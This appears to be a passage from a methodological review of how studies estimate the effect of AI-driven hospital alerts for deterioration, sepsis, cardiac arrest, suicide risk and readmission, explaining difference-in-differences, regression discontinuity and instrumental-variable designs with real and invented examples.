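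Anderson said in June 2024 that mortality across the hospitals had fallen by 20% in two years. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the flagship hospital began piloting the index in May 2023, that three more hospitals tested it later that year, and that it went live across the group only in March 2024. So most of the hospitals had used it for about three months when Anderson gave his figure. Unless nearly all of the improvement came in those months or at the pilot sites, deaths were already falling before the hospitals began using the alert. His figure covers all patients, not just those at high risk, and he did not explain how the group had calculated it, so it is only a rough guide to the trend.

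The hospitals also changed their rapid response teams. Anderson told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project had shown the need to standardise the teams and make sure a full one was available day and night. Because the hospitals strengthened both the alert and the teams that respond to it, the result is at best the combined effect of the two. The study might have come close to measuring the effect of the alert alone if the hospitals had kept the same teams and only added the notification.

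According to Rutgers Health, the researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". This fairly describes what the hospitals did, but the study had no group that used the algorithm without the partnership, so it can't show that the partnership made the difference. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, credits the notifications specifically, but more cautiously than Pennic, who writes that the study "proved" they reduced deaths.

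Pennic also takes the lack of a surge in intensive care transfers as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers. The number of transfers could stay level for other reasons, such as a shortage of beds. Anderson says the alerts get patients into intensive care sooner.

### Patients just below the threshold

Nahass and colleagues also examined patients whose scores fell just below the threshold and did not trigger a notification. After adjustment, mortality among these patients did not change. This design is considerably stronger than that of the San Diego study, which had no comparison group from the same months.

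The end of a COVID-19 wave, a general improvement in nursing or a change in how the hospitals recorded illnesses should have affected patients with scores of 55 as well as those with scores of 65. If only the higher-scoring group improved, these explanations are much less likely, and the cause was probably something that reached mainly that group.

The notification fits that description, but so do several of the other changes. Better intensive care staffing, better care of patients on ventilators, and a rapid response team that is fully staffed at 3 a.m. all help the sickest patients most, and the team helps them even when a nurse calls it without an alert. These changes wouldn't necessarily lower deaths among patients below the threshold, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the notification's.

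Outcomes below the threshold may also have improved modestly even when a study reports no significant change there. If the odds ratio below the threshold were 0.90, for example, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.04, the change would not be significant, yet a general improvement of that size would account for about half of the effect above the threshold. The fair test is whether the two groups changed by different amounts, with a margin of error for the difference. Researchers can also compare only patients just above and just below the threshold, an approach called regression discontinuity, which has its own requirements.

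### Two studies from Penn

In 2015, Craig Umscheid and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania described an early warning system for sepsis in the Journal of Hospital Medicine that used fixed rules instead of machine learning. When a ward patient had at least four abnormal results at once, the software notified the treating clinician, the nurse and the rapid response coordinator, who were all expected to evaluate the patient at the bedside immediately. The researchers compared the same summer months in 2012 and 2013, which avoids the seasonal problem in the San Diego study. After the change, patients received early sepsis care more often and more of them moved to intensive care. Fewer patients with sepsis died, but the difference could have been due to chance. Staff also recorded sepsis more often after the change, so surveillance bias could have produced some of the difference.

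Penn later tried a machine-learning model. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019) compared 22,280 admissions from a silent period, when clinicians did not receive the alerts, with 32,184 admissions from a period when they did. Lactate tests and intravenous fluids increased slightly with the alerts on, and patients who went to intensive care got there sooner. Mortality did not change significantly.

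The silent period makes this one of the better before-and-after designs, because the model could identify patients the same way before and after the alert went live. The null result is easy to explain. The model detected only 26% of the patients who developed severe sepsis or septic shock, and 71% of its alerts were false. Few of the prescribers who answered Ginestra and colleagues' survey thought the alert had changed the patient's care. Such an alert could still save an occasional life, but a study of 54,000 admissions would probably not detect the effect.

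Comparing the two Penn studies with the RWJBarnabas results can't establish which form of review works best, because the models, patients and years all differ. But a bedside visit evidently doesn't guarantee a clear fall in deaths, since the first Penn system required one and its effect on mortality was uncertain.

### Counting lives saved

Hospitals often announce their results as a number of lives saved. Because nobody can observe that number, hospitals calculate it by subtracting the deaths that occurred from the deaths they expected, so it depends on how they chose the expected figure.

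Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024, before any peer review, that RWJBarnabas had cut inpatient mortality by 15% in the first six months and saved about 100 lives. That estimate assumes that the 2023 death rate would have continued without the alert. Boussina and colleagues assumed that San Diego's death rate would have risen, and estimated that 22 lives were saved. If they had used the earlier death rate as their baseline, as RWJBarnabas did, their estimate would have been about 9. RWJBarnabas also reported a 27% fall in mortality among patients transferred to intensive care during its pilot. Mortality in this group would fall even if no patient benefited, if the alert led staff to transfer some patients who were less ill.

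Tampa General Hospital in Florida has also credited its sepsis alert system with saving lives, apparently without a peer-reviewed analysis to support the claim. The system may work well, but to judge the claim, readers would need to know how many deaths the hospital expected, how it estimated that number, and how many patients it diagnosed with sepsis before and after it switched the system on.

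## Studies that compare hospitals and wards with and without the alert

Wards and hospitals that haven't switched on an alert are a better guide than a hospital's own past to what would have happened without it, because they go through the same winters, epidemics and changes in record-keeping. Most studies that make this comparison still estimate the package effect.

### Difference-in-differences

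The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in outcomes where the alert went live and subtract the change over the same period where it didn't:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose mortality on ward A falls from 10% to 8% after the alert is introduced, while mortality on ward B, which has no alert, falls from 9% to 8%. Mortality fell by 1 percentage point more on ward A than on ward B, so the estimated effect of the alert is a reduction of 1 percentage point. A before-and-after study of ward A alone would have given an estimate of 2 percentage points.

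The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the alert, ward A's death rate would have changed by the same amount as ward B's. The two rates can differ at the start. Nobody can observe what would have happened on ward A without the alert, so researchers usually check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out the effect of something else that happened on ward A in the same month as the alert, such as the arrival of extra nurses.

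Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether changes in mortality are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If better care cuts deaths by a fifth everywhere and the alert has no effect, mortality might fall from 10% to 8% in a ward with the alert and from 5% to 4% in a ward without it. Subtracting one change from the other gives the alert a false benefit of one percentage point, while comparing the proportional changes correctly shows no benefit.

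### When hospitals start at different times

Large hospital groups usually switch an alert on at a few sites at a time. Each site can then serve as a comparison for the others until its own start date. The difficulty comes afterward, if the analysis goes on using a site as a comparison once it has the alert. In this invented example nothing else affects mortality, and the alert lowers it by one point in its first year and three points in its second, as staff get used to it:

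| Invented mortality | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, alert from year 2 | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Hospital B, alert from year 3 | 20% | 20% | 19% |

Between years 1 and 2, A improves by one point relative to B, which correctly measures the alert's effect. Between years 2 and 3, B switches its alert on and improves by one point, but A improves by two, so B's alert appears to have raised mortality. A standard regression that assumes a constant effect averages the two comparisons and, with these figures, finds no effect. If the alert's benefit faded with time, the regression would overstate it. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each new site only with sites that have not yet started using the alert.

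Researchers can't use alerts to identify comparable patients at sites without them, so they use silent scores. They apply the same model and threshold to the records of every hospital and select all the patients whose scores crossed the threshold. Selection then doesn't depend on what a clinician decided, whereas it did in the TREWS analysis.

Researchers can calculate the score live in the background or years later, but they should use the same method for both groups, because a later calculation may include laboratory results that had not reached the record in time for a real alert. Using each patient's first alert is also safest, because treatment and extra monitoring change later scores once staff have responded.

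### Kaiser's 19 hospitals

The largest study of this kind evaluated Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, in which remote nurses read the chart and call the hospital. Escobar and colleagues followed 548,838 hospitalizations at 19 hospitals from August 2015 to February 2019. The programme started at the first hospital in August 2016 and at the last in January 2019. The researchers calculated scores from stored records for every site and found that the patient's score reached the alert threshold in 43,949 of the hospitalizations.

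| | With programme | Without programme | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations reaching threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 | |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |
| Alive and out of hospital at 30 days, with no readmission | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) |

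The order of the rollout was mostly not random. Kaiser ranked the hospitals by how many deaths and other outcomes it expected at each, and the top three went first, in random order. For the other 16, the order depended on geography and on where the implementation teams could work. Hospitals that were easy to reach or well organised may have started earlier, though every hospital eventually joined and none could opt out.

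Timing is a bigger concern. The group without the programme includes everyone who reached the threshold in the year before the first hospital started, so its patients were, on average, treated at an earlier date. If death rates were falling for other reasons, the programme would look more effective than it was. To account for this, the researchers gave each hospital its own baseline and fitted a smooth curve for the trend that all the hospitals shared. They also adjusted for season, age, diagnosis and severity of illness. The relative reduction in the death rate was 23% before these adjustments and 16% after them.

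Raw mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, but the pattern of the falls suggests that the results needed adjusting for time. At the first three hospitals, which treated nearly half of the programme's patients, mortality fell from about 22% to 17%. At the last eight, which had run the programme for less than six months, it fell from about 20% to 12%. A programme is unlikely to work best when it is new, so other things were probably lowering deaths late in the study. A few late deaths may also be missing, because the researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors.

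The model also assumes a constant effect, although Kaiser kept improving its computing and procedures during the rollout. If those improvements increased the benefit, the 16% estimate may be too low, as in the invented example.

Escobar and colleagues also analyzed the 504,889 hospitalizations in which the patient never reached the alert threshold, to see whether attention to flagged patients harmed the rest. They found no sign of harm, with an adjusted relative risk of death of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). This also makes it less likely that a general improvement in care explains the main result, since that should have helped these patients too. The fall in intensive care admissions is harder to explain, since it was 6% among patients without an alert and 9% among those with one. The rapid response nurses' rounds may have helped patients who never had an alert, or Kaiser may have been using intensive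 care less for unrelated reasons.

The researchers estimated 3.8 fewer deaths per 100 patients who reached the threshold, or about one death avoided for every 26 alerts. Across all eligible patients, that is 3.0 fewer deaths per 1,000. They converted this to 520 fewer deaths a year among about 153,000 hospitalizations, but 3.0 per 1,000 of those would be about 460. The figure of 520 fits the total that includes patients admitted directly to intensive care, who were not eligible for the programme.

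### What started along with the alert

Each Kaiser hospital that joined the programme got round-the-clock rapid response nurses as well as the alerts and the remote nurses, and implementation teams trained its clinical staff in every part of the programme. The 16% reduction is the combined effect of the alerts, the nurses and the training.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, describe Kaiser's outcomes as confounded by the restructured teams and extra staff. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the model's own contribution. But a hospital considering the whole programme would also be paying for the nurses, so a comparison that includes their effect is the relevant one.

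Several findings suggest that the nurses mattered a good deal. Escobar and colleagues note that their result is similar in size to those of other studies of rapid response systems, and they cite a hospital where mortality fell after it introduced such a system with scores that staff calculated by hand. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* credits workflow and close collaboration between staff as well as the software. None of these findings measures how much of the effect came from the nurses. To measure that, Kaiser would have had to give some hospitals the nurses and training several months before the alerts.

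The paper has little data on what clinicians did, and doesn't give the number of alerts that led to a call or a bedside visit. The researchers found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or whether patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. Patients under the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that a broad change in hospital culture caused the improvement. Such a large benefit with so little visible change in treatment is a reason for some caution, although hospital records would not show that a doctor had arrived two hours sooner.

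### Comparison wards in the same hospital

A single hospital can use this design if only some of its wards get the alert. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) used it at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto to study CHARTWatch, an early warning system for patient deterioration. General medicine had the alerts from November 2020 to June 2022, and the researchers compared those months with November 2016 to June 2020. They looked at the same periods in cardiology, nephrology and respirology, which never had the alerts. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, reports results for 13,649 patients in general medicine and 8,470 in the comparison wards. The researchers excluded palliative patients and anyone with COVID-19 or influenza.

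| | Mortality before | Mortality after | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Comparison wards | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28) |

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction, but this is the change in general medicine alone and does not account for the comparison wards, where deaths also fell. Subtracting the fall in the comparison wards leaves a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, or three deaths per 1,000 patients. In relative terms, dividing 0.74 for general medicine by 0.89 for the comparison wards gives 0.83, a 17% reduction. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the plausible range for this ratio at about 0.5 to 1.3, so the study is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. According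 to The SGEM, even the simple before-and-after result would have lost statistical significance if seven patients had been reclassified.

The pandemic also makes the result less certain, because nearly all of the earlier period came before COVID-19 and all of the later one during it. Leaving out infected patients doesn't remove the pandemic's effects on staffing or on who came to hospital for other reasons, and those effects may have differed between general medicine and, for instance, cardiology. Four of the researchers invented CHARTWatch and may acquire stakes in the company that bought it. The SGEM's guest reviewer, who generally agreed with the paper's cautious conclusions, directs AI commercialization at the same hospital network.

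CHARTWatch also came with a set response for high-risk patients. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* adds that charge nurses used the risk information to assign nurses to patients. These assignments could help a patient even if no one formally confirmed an alert. The study estimates the combined effect of the alert and all of these responses.

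### Silent and visible alerts in English hospitals

A London hospital network ran its sepsis alert silently before making it visible in stages. Health Data Management's *Digital alert helps speeds sepsis treatment in test at London system* describes the live version, a pop-up for nurses. If a clinician confirmed the suspicion of sepsis, staff could open a treatment pathway from the record. *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multisite hospital network* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2019) compares patients whose alerts were visible with those whose alerts were silent. It uses inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to patients who resemble the other group, so that the two groups match on recorded characteristics.

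HealthDay News (2019) reports an odds ratio for death of 0.76 with the visible alert. Because both groups had crossed the same threshold, this is much better evidence than a comparison of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. But the network did not randomize the order in which it introduced the alert, and weighting can't balance unrecorded factors. The result reflects the combined effect of the pop-up, the nurse's check and the treatment pathway.

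A larger follow-up had less consistent results. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied four English hospital trusts, each running several hospitals. They selected patients by diagnoses of serious bacterial infection instead of sepsis, since an alert can increase how often staff record sepsis. They then compared mortality after each change with a projection of the earlier trend:

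| Trust | What it introduced | Adjusted odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper sepsis screening tool | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert using similar criteria | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert from the record-system supplier Cerner | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic record system, no sepsis alert | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Only trust C clearly improved overall. Its mortality had been rising by about 2.5% a year, so, as in San Diego, part of the estimated benefit comes from a forecast rise that did not happen. Trust B's digital alert did no better than trust A's paper form, although both trusts showed signs of a benefit for older patients.

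At Trust D, the odds of death apparently rose by 27% when the trust installed a record system, a larger change than any measured with the alerts. The researchers attribute the rise mostly to changes in how staff coded illnesses, which could distort any of these comparisons. They also looked at patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, whom a sepsis tool shouldn't help, and found no significant fall in their mortality. They analysed these patients separately and did not subtract the change in their mortality from the change in the main group.

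ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from a publicly funded research group, reports that flagged patients had 14% lower mortality. This matches the reduction given for trust C in the text of the 2025 paper, although that paper's results table implies 17%. It doesn't match the 2019 odds ratio of 0.76.

### A controlled trial without an alert-free group

Park and colleagues call their study of DeepCARS a non-randomised controlled trial, but it compared patients by how staff responded to the alert, not wards with and without it. DeepCARS, made by the Korean company VUNO, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs. During 2023 it was visible on all the general wards of Inha University Hospital, and 2,906 of 35,627 admissions triggered an alert. The researchers put 1,409 of these in the "guided" group because staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24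 hours. The other 1,497, for whom staff did neither, became the "usual care" group.

Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group, with an adjusted risk ratio of 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88). In-hospital mortality was 1.70% against 2.74%. There were few arrests, 15 against 31. More importantly, every patient had an alert, so the study has the same weakness as the TREWS analysis. It measures the association between responding to an alert and patient outcomes, and doesn't show the effect of installing DeepCARS.

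The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and Park and colleagues acknowledge that many of the usual care patients were admitted outside those hours. They adjusted for the day of admission but not the time of day. Patients who arrested before anybody responded would presumably also count as usual care. The score is designed to predict arrests within 24 hours, so some could have happened before a response. If about 15 of the 31 arrests did, they would account for the whole difference. The survival curves start at the alert for usual care patients but at the response for guided patients, so they leave out the dangerous hours between alert and response for the guided group only.

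The researchers argue that hidden confounding is unlikely to explain the result, because an unrecorded factor would need a risk ratio of 3.1 with both the response and cardiac arrest. A risk ratio of 1.5 with both would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, and the team registered the trial only after it had ended. A randomised stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS is under way.

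### When the trends are not parallel

Evaluating REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme of the US Veterans Health Administration, required a more complex comparison. Each month a model ranks patients by suicide risk and flags the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities. A coordinator sees the list and contacts each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment plan and tries to reach the patient.

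People often enter the top tier just after a crisis, such as a suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission, because the model counts these events. Most then have fewer of them over the next six months, with or without a programme. This regression to the mean is stronger in the top tier than just below it, so the two groups' trends aren't parallel. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tested the assumption of parallel trends and found that it failed for most outcomes. They therefore used triple differences, which subtract the gap between the same two tiers before the programme began. They identified the earlier patients by running the model on records from 2014 and 2015.

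| Change in psychiatric admissions per person over six months | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During REACH VET | −0.77 | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| Before REACH VET | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.16 |

A before-and-after study would have estimated that the programme reduced admissions by 0.77 per person, and ordinary difference-in-differences would have given a reduction of 0.22. With triple differences, the estimated reduction is 0.06, or 0.08 after adjustment for age and sex.

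The analysis covered 173,313 people and included everyone the model flagged, whether or not a clinician reviewed the case. Flagged patients completed slightly more appointments, made fewer emergency visits and were more likely to get a new safety plan. Documented suicide attempts fell by 2 percentage points before adjustment and 5 after. The adjustment was only for age and sex, which differed little between the groups, so it should not have more than doubled the estimate. The direction of this result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Small differences in the earlier trends also remained for most outcomes.

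Neither suicides nor deaths overall fell detectably. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up and found a hazard ratio for suicide of 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) at 12 months and 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) at 24. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports that the model had not flagged 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide, which also limits the programme's reach.

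Between March 2017 and December 2018, the share of patients flagged by REACH VET whose care a clinician evaluated rose from 46% to 88%, and the share whom staff reached rose from 32% to 61%. If the model stayed the same, comparing the early and late months, again with the tier below as a control, could give a rough estimate of the effect of human review. McCarthy and colleagues report only the effect of the whole programme and said they could not test its components separately.

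## Studies that use the alert threshold or an instrument to isolate an effect

Regression discontinuity compares patients whose scores peak just below the alert threshold with patients whose scores just reach it, and both groups can come from the same ward and month. If the alert goes off at a score of 65, a patient who peaks at 64.8 has no alert and a patient who reaches 65.2 has one, though the two are about equally ill. If outcomes change gradually as the score rises but jump at the threshold, the jump estimates the effect of crossing it. The RWJBarnabas researchers also looked at patients just below their threshold, but to follow changes over time rather than to measure a jump.

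### How researchers measure the jump

Comparing the average outcome on each side would be misleading, because patients above the threshold are sicker. Suppose the risk of death rises by half a percentage point with each point of the score and the alert does nothing. Patients up to 7 points above the threshold would still die more often than patients up to 7 points below it, by about 3.5 percentage points. Researchers therefore fit a separate line to the outcomes on each side and compare the two lines at the threshold itself:

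effect = (predicted outcome just above) − (predicted outcome just below)

If the line fitted to patients scoring below the threshold reaches 18% mortality at a score of 65, and the line fitted to patients above it starts at 15%, the estimated effect is a 3-percentage-point reduction in mortality.

Researchers fit the lines only to patients within a window around the threshold. The window's width is called the bandwidth. Widening the window includes more patients and so reduces the margin of error, but a straight line may then fit them badly.

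Patients just above and just below the threshold should be alike even in ways nobody recorded, which adjustment can't guarantee. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, give an example from 156,028 emergency patients who had a D-dimer test for a suspected clot in the lung. Patients above the cutoff for a scan averaged about 60 years old and those below it about 50, but the difference was much smaller near the cutoff.

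Researchers can check for problems with a comparison at the alert threshold in several ways. Age, other baseline traits and the number of patients shouldn't jump at the threshold. A cluster of patients just below it might mean that nurses were rechecking borderline measurements to avoid an alert. The result should be similar with other reasonable windows around the threshold, and outcomes shouldn't jump at an artificial threshold where alerting doesn't change. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that passing these checks doesn't prove that the comparison is free of problems.

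### Stanford's deterioration alert

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. Stanford used the same Epic Deterioration Index as RWJBarnabas but responded to alerts differently. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and physician and prompted them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. It didn't require any particular treatment. Ron Li, the senior author, told Stanford Medicine (2024) that the system helps clinicians connect with each other more effectively.

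The units admitted 9,938 patients between January 2021 and November 2022, but only 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The main outcome was an escalation, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
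| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |

Age and other illnesses didn't jump at the threshold, and patients didn't cluster on one side of it. The researchers also ran the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts, before the launch or on other units. Among these patients, escalations were 2.7 percentage points more common just above 65 (−3.7 to 9.1), a difference that chance could explain. This is good evidence that crossing 65 makes no difference when nobody gets an alert.

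The size of the benefit is much less certain. An automatic procedure chose a window of 6.09 points, which gave a reduction of 11.9 points, but the researchers thought an outlier had influenced it and used 7 instead. Their estimates favoured the alert at every width they tried, from 1 to 15 points, but the intervals included zero for windows wider than 9 points.

Clinicians also decide whether to make most escalations. If the alert has already brought a nurse and a physician together, they may see no need to call the rapid response team, whether or not the patient improves. Fewer calls counted as a success at Stanford, whereas the RWJBarnabas alert was meant to increase them. Deaths are harder to misinterpret, but the interval for deaths is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

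### When the response changes the score

The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, but the analysis needed one score per patient, so Gallo and colleagues used the highest score before any escalation or death. This can lead to comparisons between patients whose underlying risks differed. Suppose a man's score reaches 66, his doctor treats him and the score falls, but without treatment it would have reached 80 the next day. His highest score is recorded as 66, so the researchers compare him with patients who peaked at 64 and were never going to get much worse.

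Gallo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one. They were reassured that patients near the threshold reached their highest score almost as soon as their score first crossed 65. However, a successful response to the alert would produce the same pattern, because it would soon stop the score from rising.

Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, calculates how large the error can be in a simplified model with two scores per patient. If treatment only lowers later scores, some patients whose scores would have gone higher without it stay just above the threshold. The error is these patients' share of everyone just above the threshold, multiplied by how much their untreated risk exceeds that of patients just below it. If they make up 10% of that group and their risk is 20 percentage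 points higher, the alert would look 2 percentage points worse than it is.

In that case, the extra patients would show up as a cluster just above the threshold. But if treatment lowers some scores while closer monitoring raises others, the two changes can cancel out in the patient counts, leaving no cluster even though the estimated effect is wrong. In one of Hait's examples, an alert that lowers risk by 4 points appears to raise it by 1. The example is extreme, because it assumes that an alert shifts the next score by half the length of the scale. Hait did not reanalyse the Stanford data, so it is unknown how much this error affects that result. Narrowing the window wouldn't remove the error. Using each patient's first score would remove it if early and late treatment work equally well.

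### Kaiser's calls after discharge

Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program is designed to prevent readmissions. A model estimates each patient's risk of emergency readmission or death within 30 days. A risk of at least 25% on the day of discharge serves as the alert, and a case manager then follows the patient by telephone for a month. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.5 million discharges from 21 hospitals between 2010 and 2018.

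The researchers combined two designs. Difference-in-differences compared the change among patients above the 25% threshold with the change among those below it as each hospital joined the programme. Regression discontinuity compared patients on either side of the threshold, using only discharges after the programme began. The researchers also ran a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which allows for patients who don't receive the care the threshold assigns them.

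| Method | Readmissions, percentage points (95% interval) | Deaths within 30 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −2.5 (−3.1 to −2.0) | Odds ratio 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) |
| Regression discontinuity | −2.7 (−3.2 to −2.2) | −0.7 points (−1.4 to 0.0) |
| Fuzzy regression discontinuity | −3.8 (−5.1 to −2.5) | −0.6 points (−3.1 to 0.9) |

The first two methods depend on different assumptions, so finding a fall in readmissions with both is more convincing than finding it with either alone. Their estimates for deaths differ, possibly because the first method covers everyone above 25% and the second covers only patients close to 25%. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) argue that the riskiest patients may gain less from preventive programmes than patients at lower risk. The difference could also be due to chance, since the interval for deaths reaches zero.

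A result at one threshold doesn't show what would happen if a hospital moved the threshold. Kaiser later randomised 9,959 lower-risk patients, who fell below its threshold, to the programme or usual care (Escobar, Flagg and colleagues, 2025, *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*).

Hospitals that change their thresholds anyway could learn from each change. But they often update thresholds and models in response to earlier patients' results, so one patient's treatment can affect whether the next gets an alert. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* by calculating the score each patient would have had under earlier versions of the model and threshold. In a simulated heart disease programme whose threshold rose from 10% to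 about 18%, they estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 points, when the true figure was 24.7. They have tested the method only on simulated programmes.

### What switches on at the threshold

At Stanford, a score of 65 triggered the message, a meeting between the nurse and physician, and the checklist. Gallo and colleagues say they evaluated all of these together with the model, not the model alone. Cattaneo and Titiunik give the general rule that researchers can't attribute a jump in outcomes at a cutoff to one part of a patient's care if another part changes at the same cutoff. Patients just below the alert threshold get neither the alert nor the review, while patients just above it get the alert and usually the review, so simply comparing the two groups estimates the combined effect of the alert and review.

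The design can isolate the effect of the alert or of the human review only if the other is the same on both sides of the threshold. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* comes close to meeting this condition. Laboratories flag a prostate test as abnormal when the result is above an upper limit. Doctors receive the number either way, and the arrangement for reading results stays the same, so a jump in follow-up investigations at the limit measures the flag's effect on what doctors do. It does not measure the effect on patients' health.

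A hospital could measure the effect of human review by adding a second threshold. For example, it might alert the treating doctor at a score of 60 and, from 75 upward, also have a remote nurse read the chart. Because doctors would be alerted to patients on both sides of 75, the jump in outcomes at 75 would measure the effect of adding the nurse's review.

Kaiser's programme also had a threshold, a predicted risk of 45%, above which case managers were supposed to telephone patients more intensively. Readmissions were 1.2 percentage points lower just above the threshold (−2.6 to 0.1). Marafino and colleagues present this result alongside evidence that the riskiest patients benefit less. But patients on both sides of the threshold were already in the programme, and enrolled patients in the higher group had an average of 5.82 contacts, compared with 5.64 in the lower group. Such a small difference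 is very unlikely to have produced a visible change in readmissions, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether the programme helps high-risk patients.

### Using the alert as an instrument

Even with only one threshold, researchers might estimate the effect of review by treating the alert as an instrument. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) describes an instrument as a "haphazard encouragement" to take a treatment. Here the alert is the encouragement and review is the treatment. According to *Just what the doctor ordered* (2023), an instrument must strongly affect who gets the treatment, be unrelated to unmeasured confounders, and affect the outcome only through the treatment.

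In this invented hospital, staff review 10% of patients just below the threshold and 60% of patients just above it. Mortality is 20% below and 19% above. The calculation divides the alert's effect on deaths by its effect on review:

1 percentage point ÷ 0.50 = 2 percentage points

In other words, 1,000 alerts lead to 500 extra reviews and 10 fewer deaths, or 2 deaths prevented per 100 extra patients reviewed. Fuzzy regression discontinuity uses the same calculation. The result applies only to the patients whom staff reviewed because of the alert, not to the 10% whom somebody would have reviewed anyway or the 40% whom nobody reviewed. The calculation assumes that an alert never makes staff less likely to review a patient.

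The method avoids comparing reviewed patients with unreviewed ones, so reviewers' tendency to choose the sicker or more obvious cases doesn't bias the results. However, its estimates are less precise. In the D-dimer study, the estimated effect of crossing the cutoff on a standard measure of kidney function was −0.1 units (−1.2 to 1.1), while the estimated effect of having the scan was −0.4 (−4.9 to 4.0). The second interval is nearly four times as wide because the cutoff changed the care of only about a quarter of patients.

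The third condition is the hardest to meet for alerts. Suppose some doctors notice the icon beside a patient's name and order antibiotics without opening the alert, and this saves 4 of the 10 lives. Review then saved only 6 lives among the 500 extra patients, or 1.2 per 100, but the formula still gives 2 per 100. If doctors saved all 10 lives by reacting to the icon alone, review would have saved none, and the formula would still give 2 per 100.

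The error is larger when the alert leads to few extra reviews. If it had led to only 100, the same 4 lives would have added 4 points to the estimate instead of 0.8. An alert can also do harm outside the review, such as by distracting a nurse from another patient, and the formula would then underestimate the benefit of review.

The third condition requires Y(1, 0) to equal Y(0, 0) in the notation of the four cells, which means that an alert without review must not affect the outcome. This assumes that one of the effects researchers want to measure is zero. The assumption may be reasonable where only a remote nurse sees the alert, as at Kaiser's hospitals with the Advance Alert Monitor. It is much less reasonable for TREWS, whose icon appears in the treating clinician's patient list.

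Incomplete records can also distort the estimate. In *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team*, doctors filled in forms for only 791 of 1,749 early-warning alerts, or 45%. They may have visited some of the other patients without recording it. If the invented hospital recorded only half of its reviews, the apparent increase in reviews would be 25 points instead of 50, and the estimated benefit of each review would double to 4 points.

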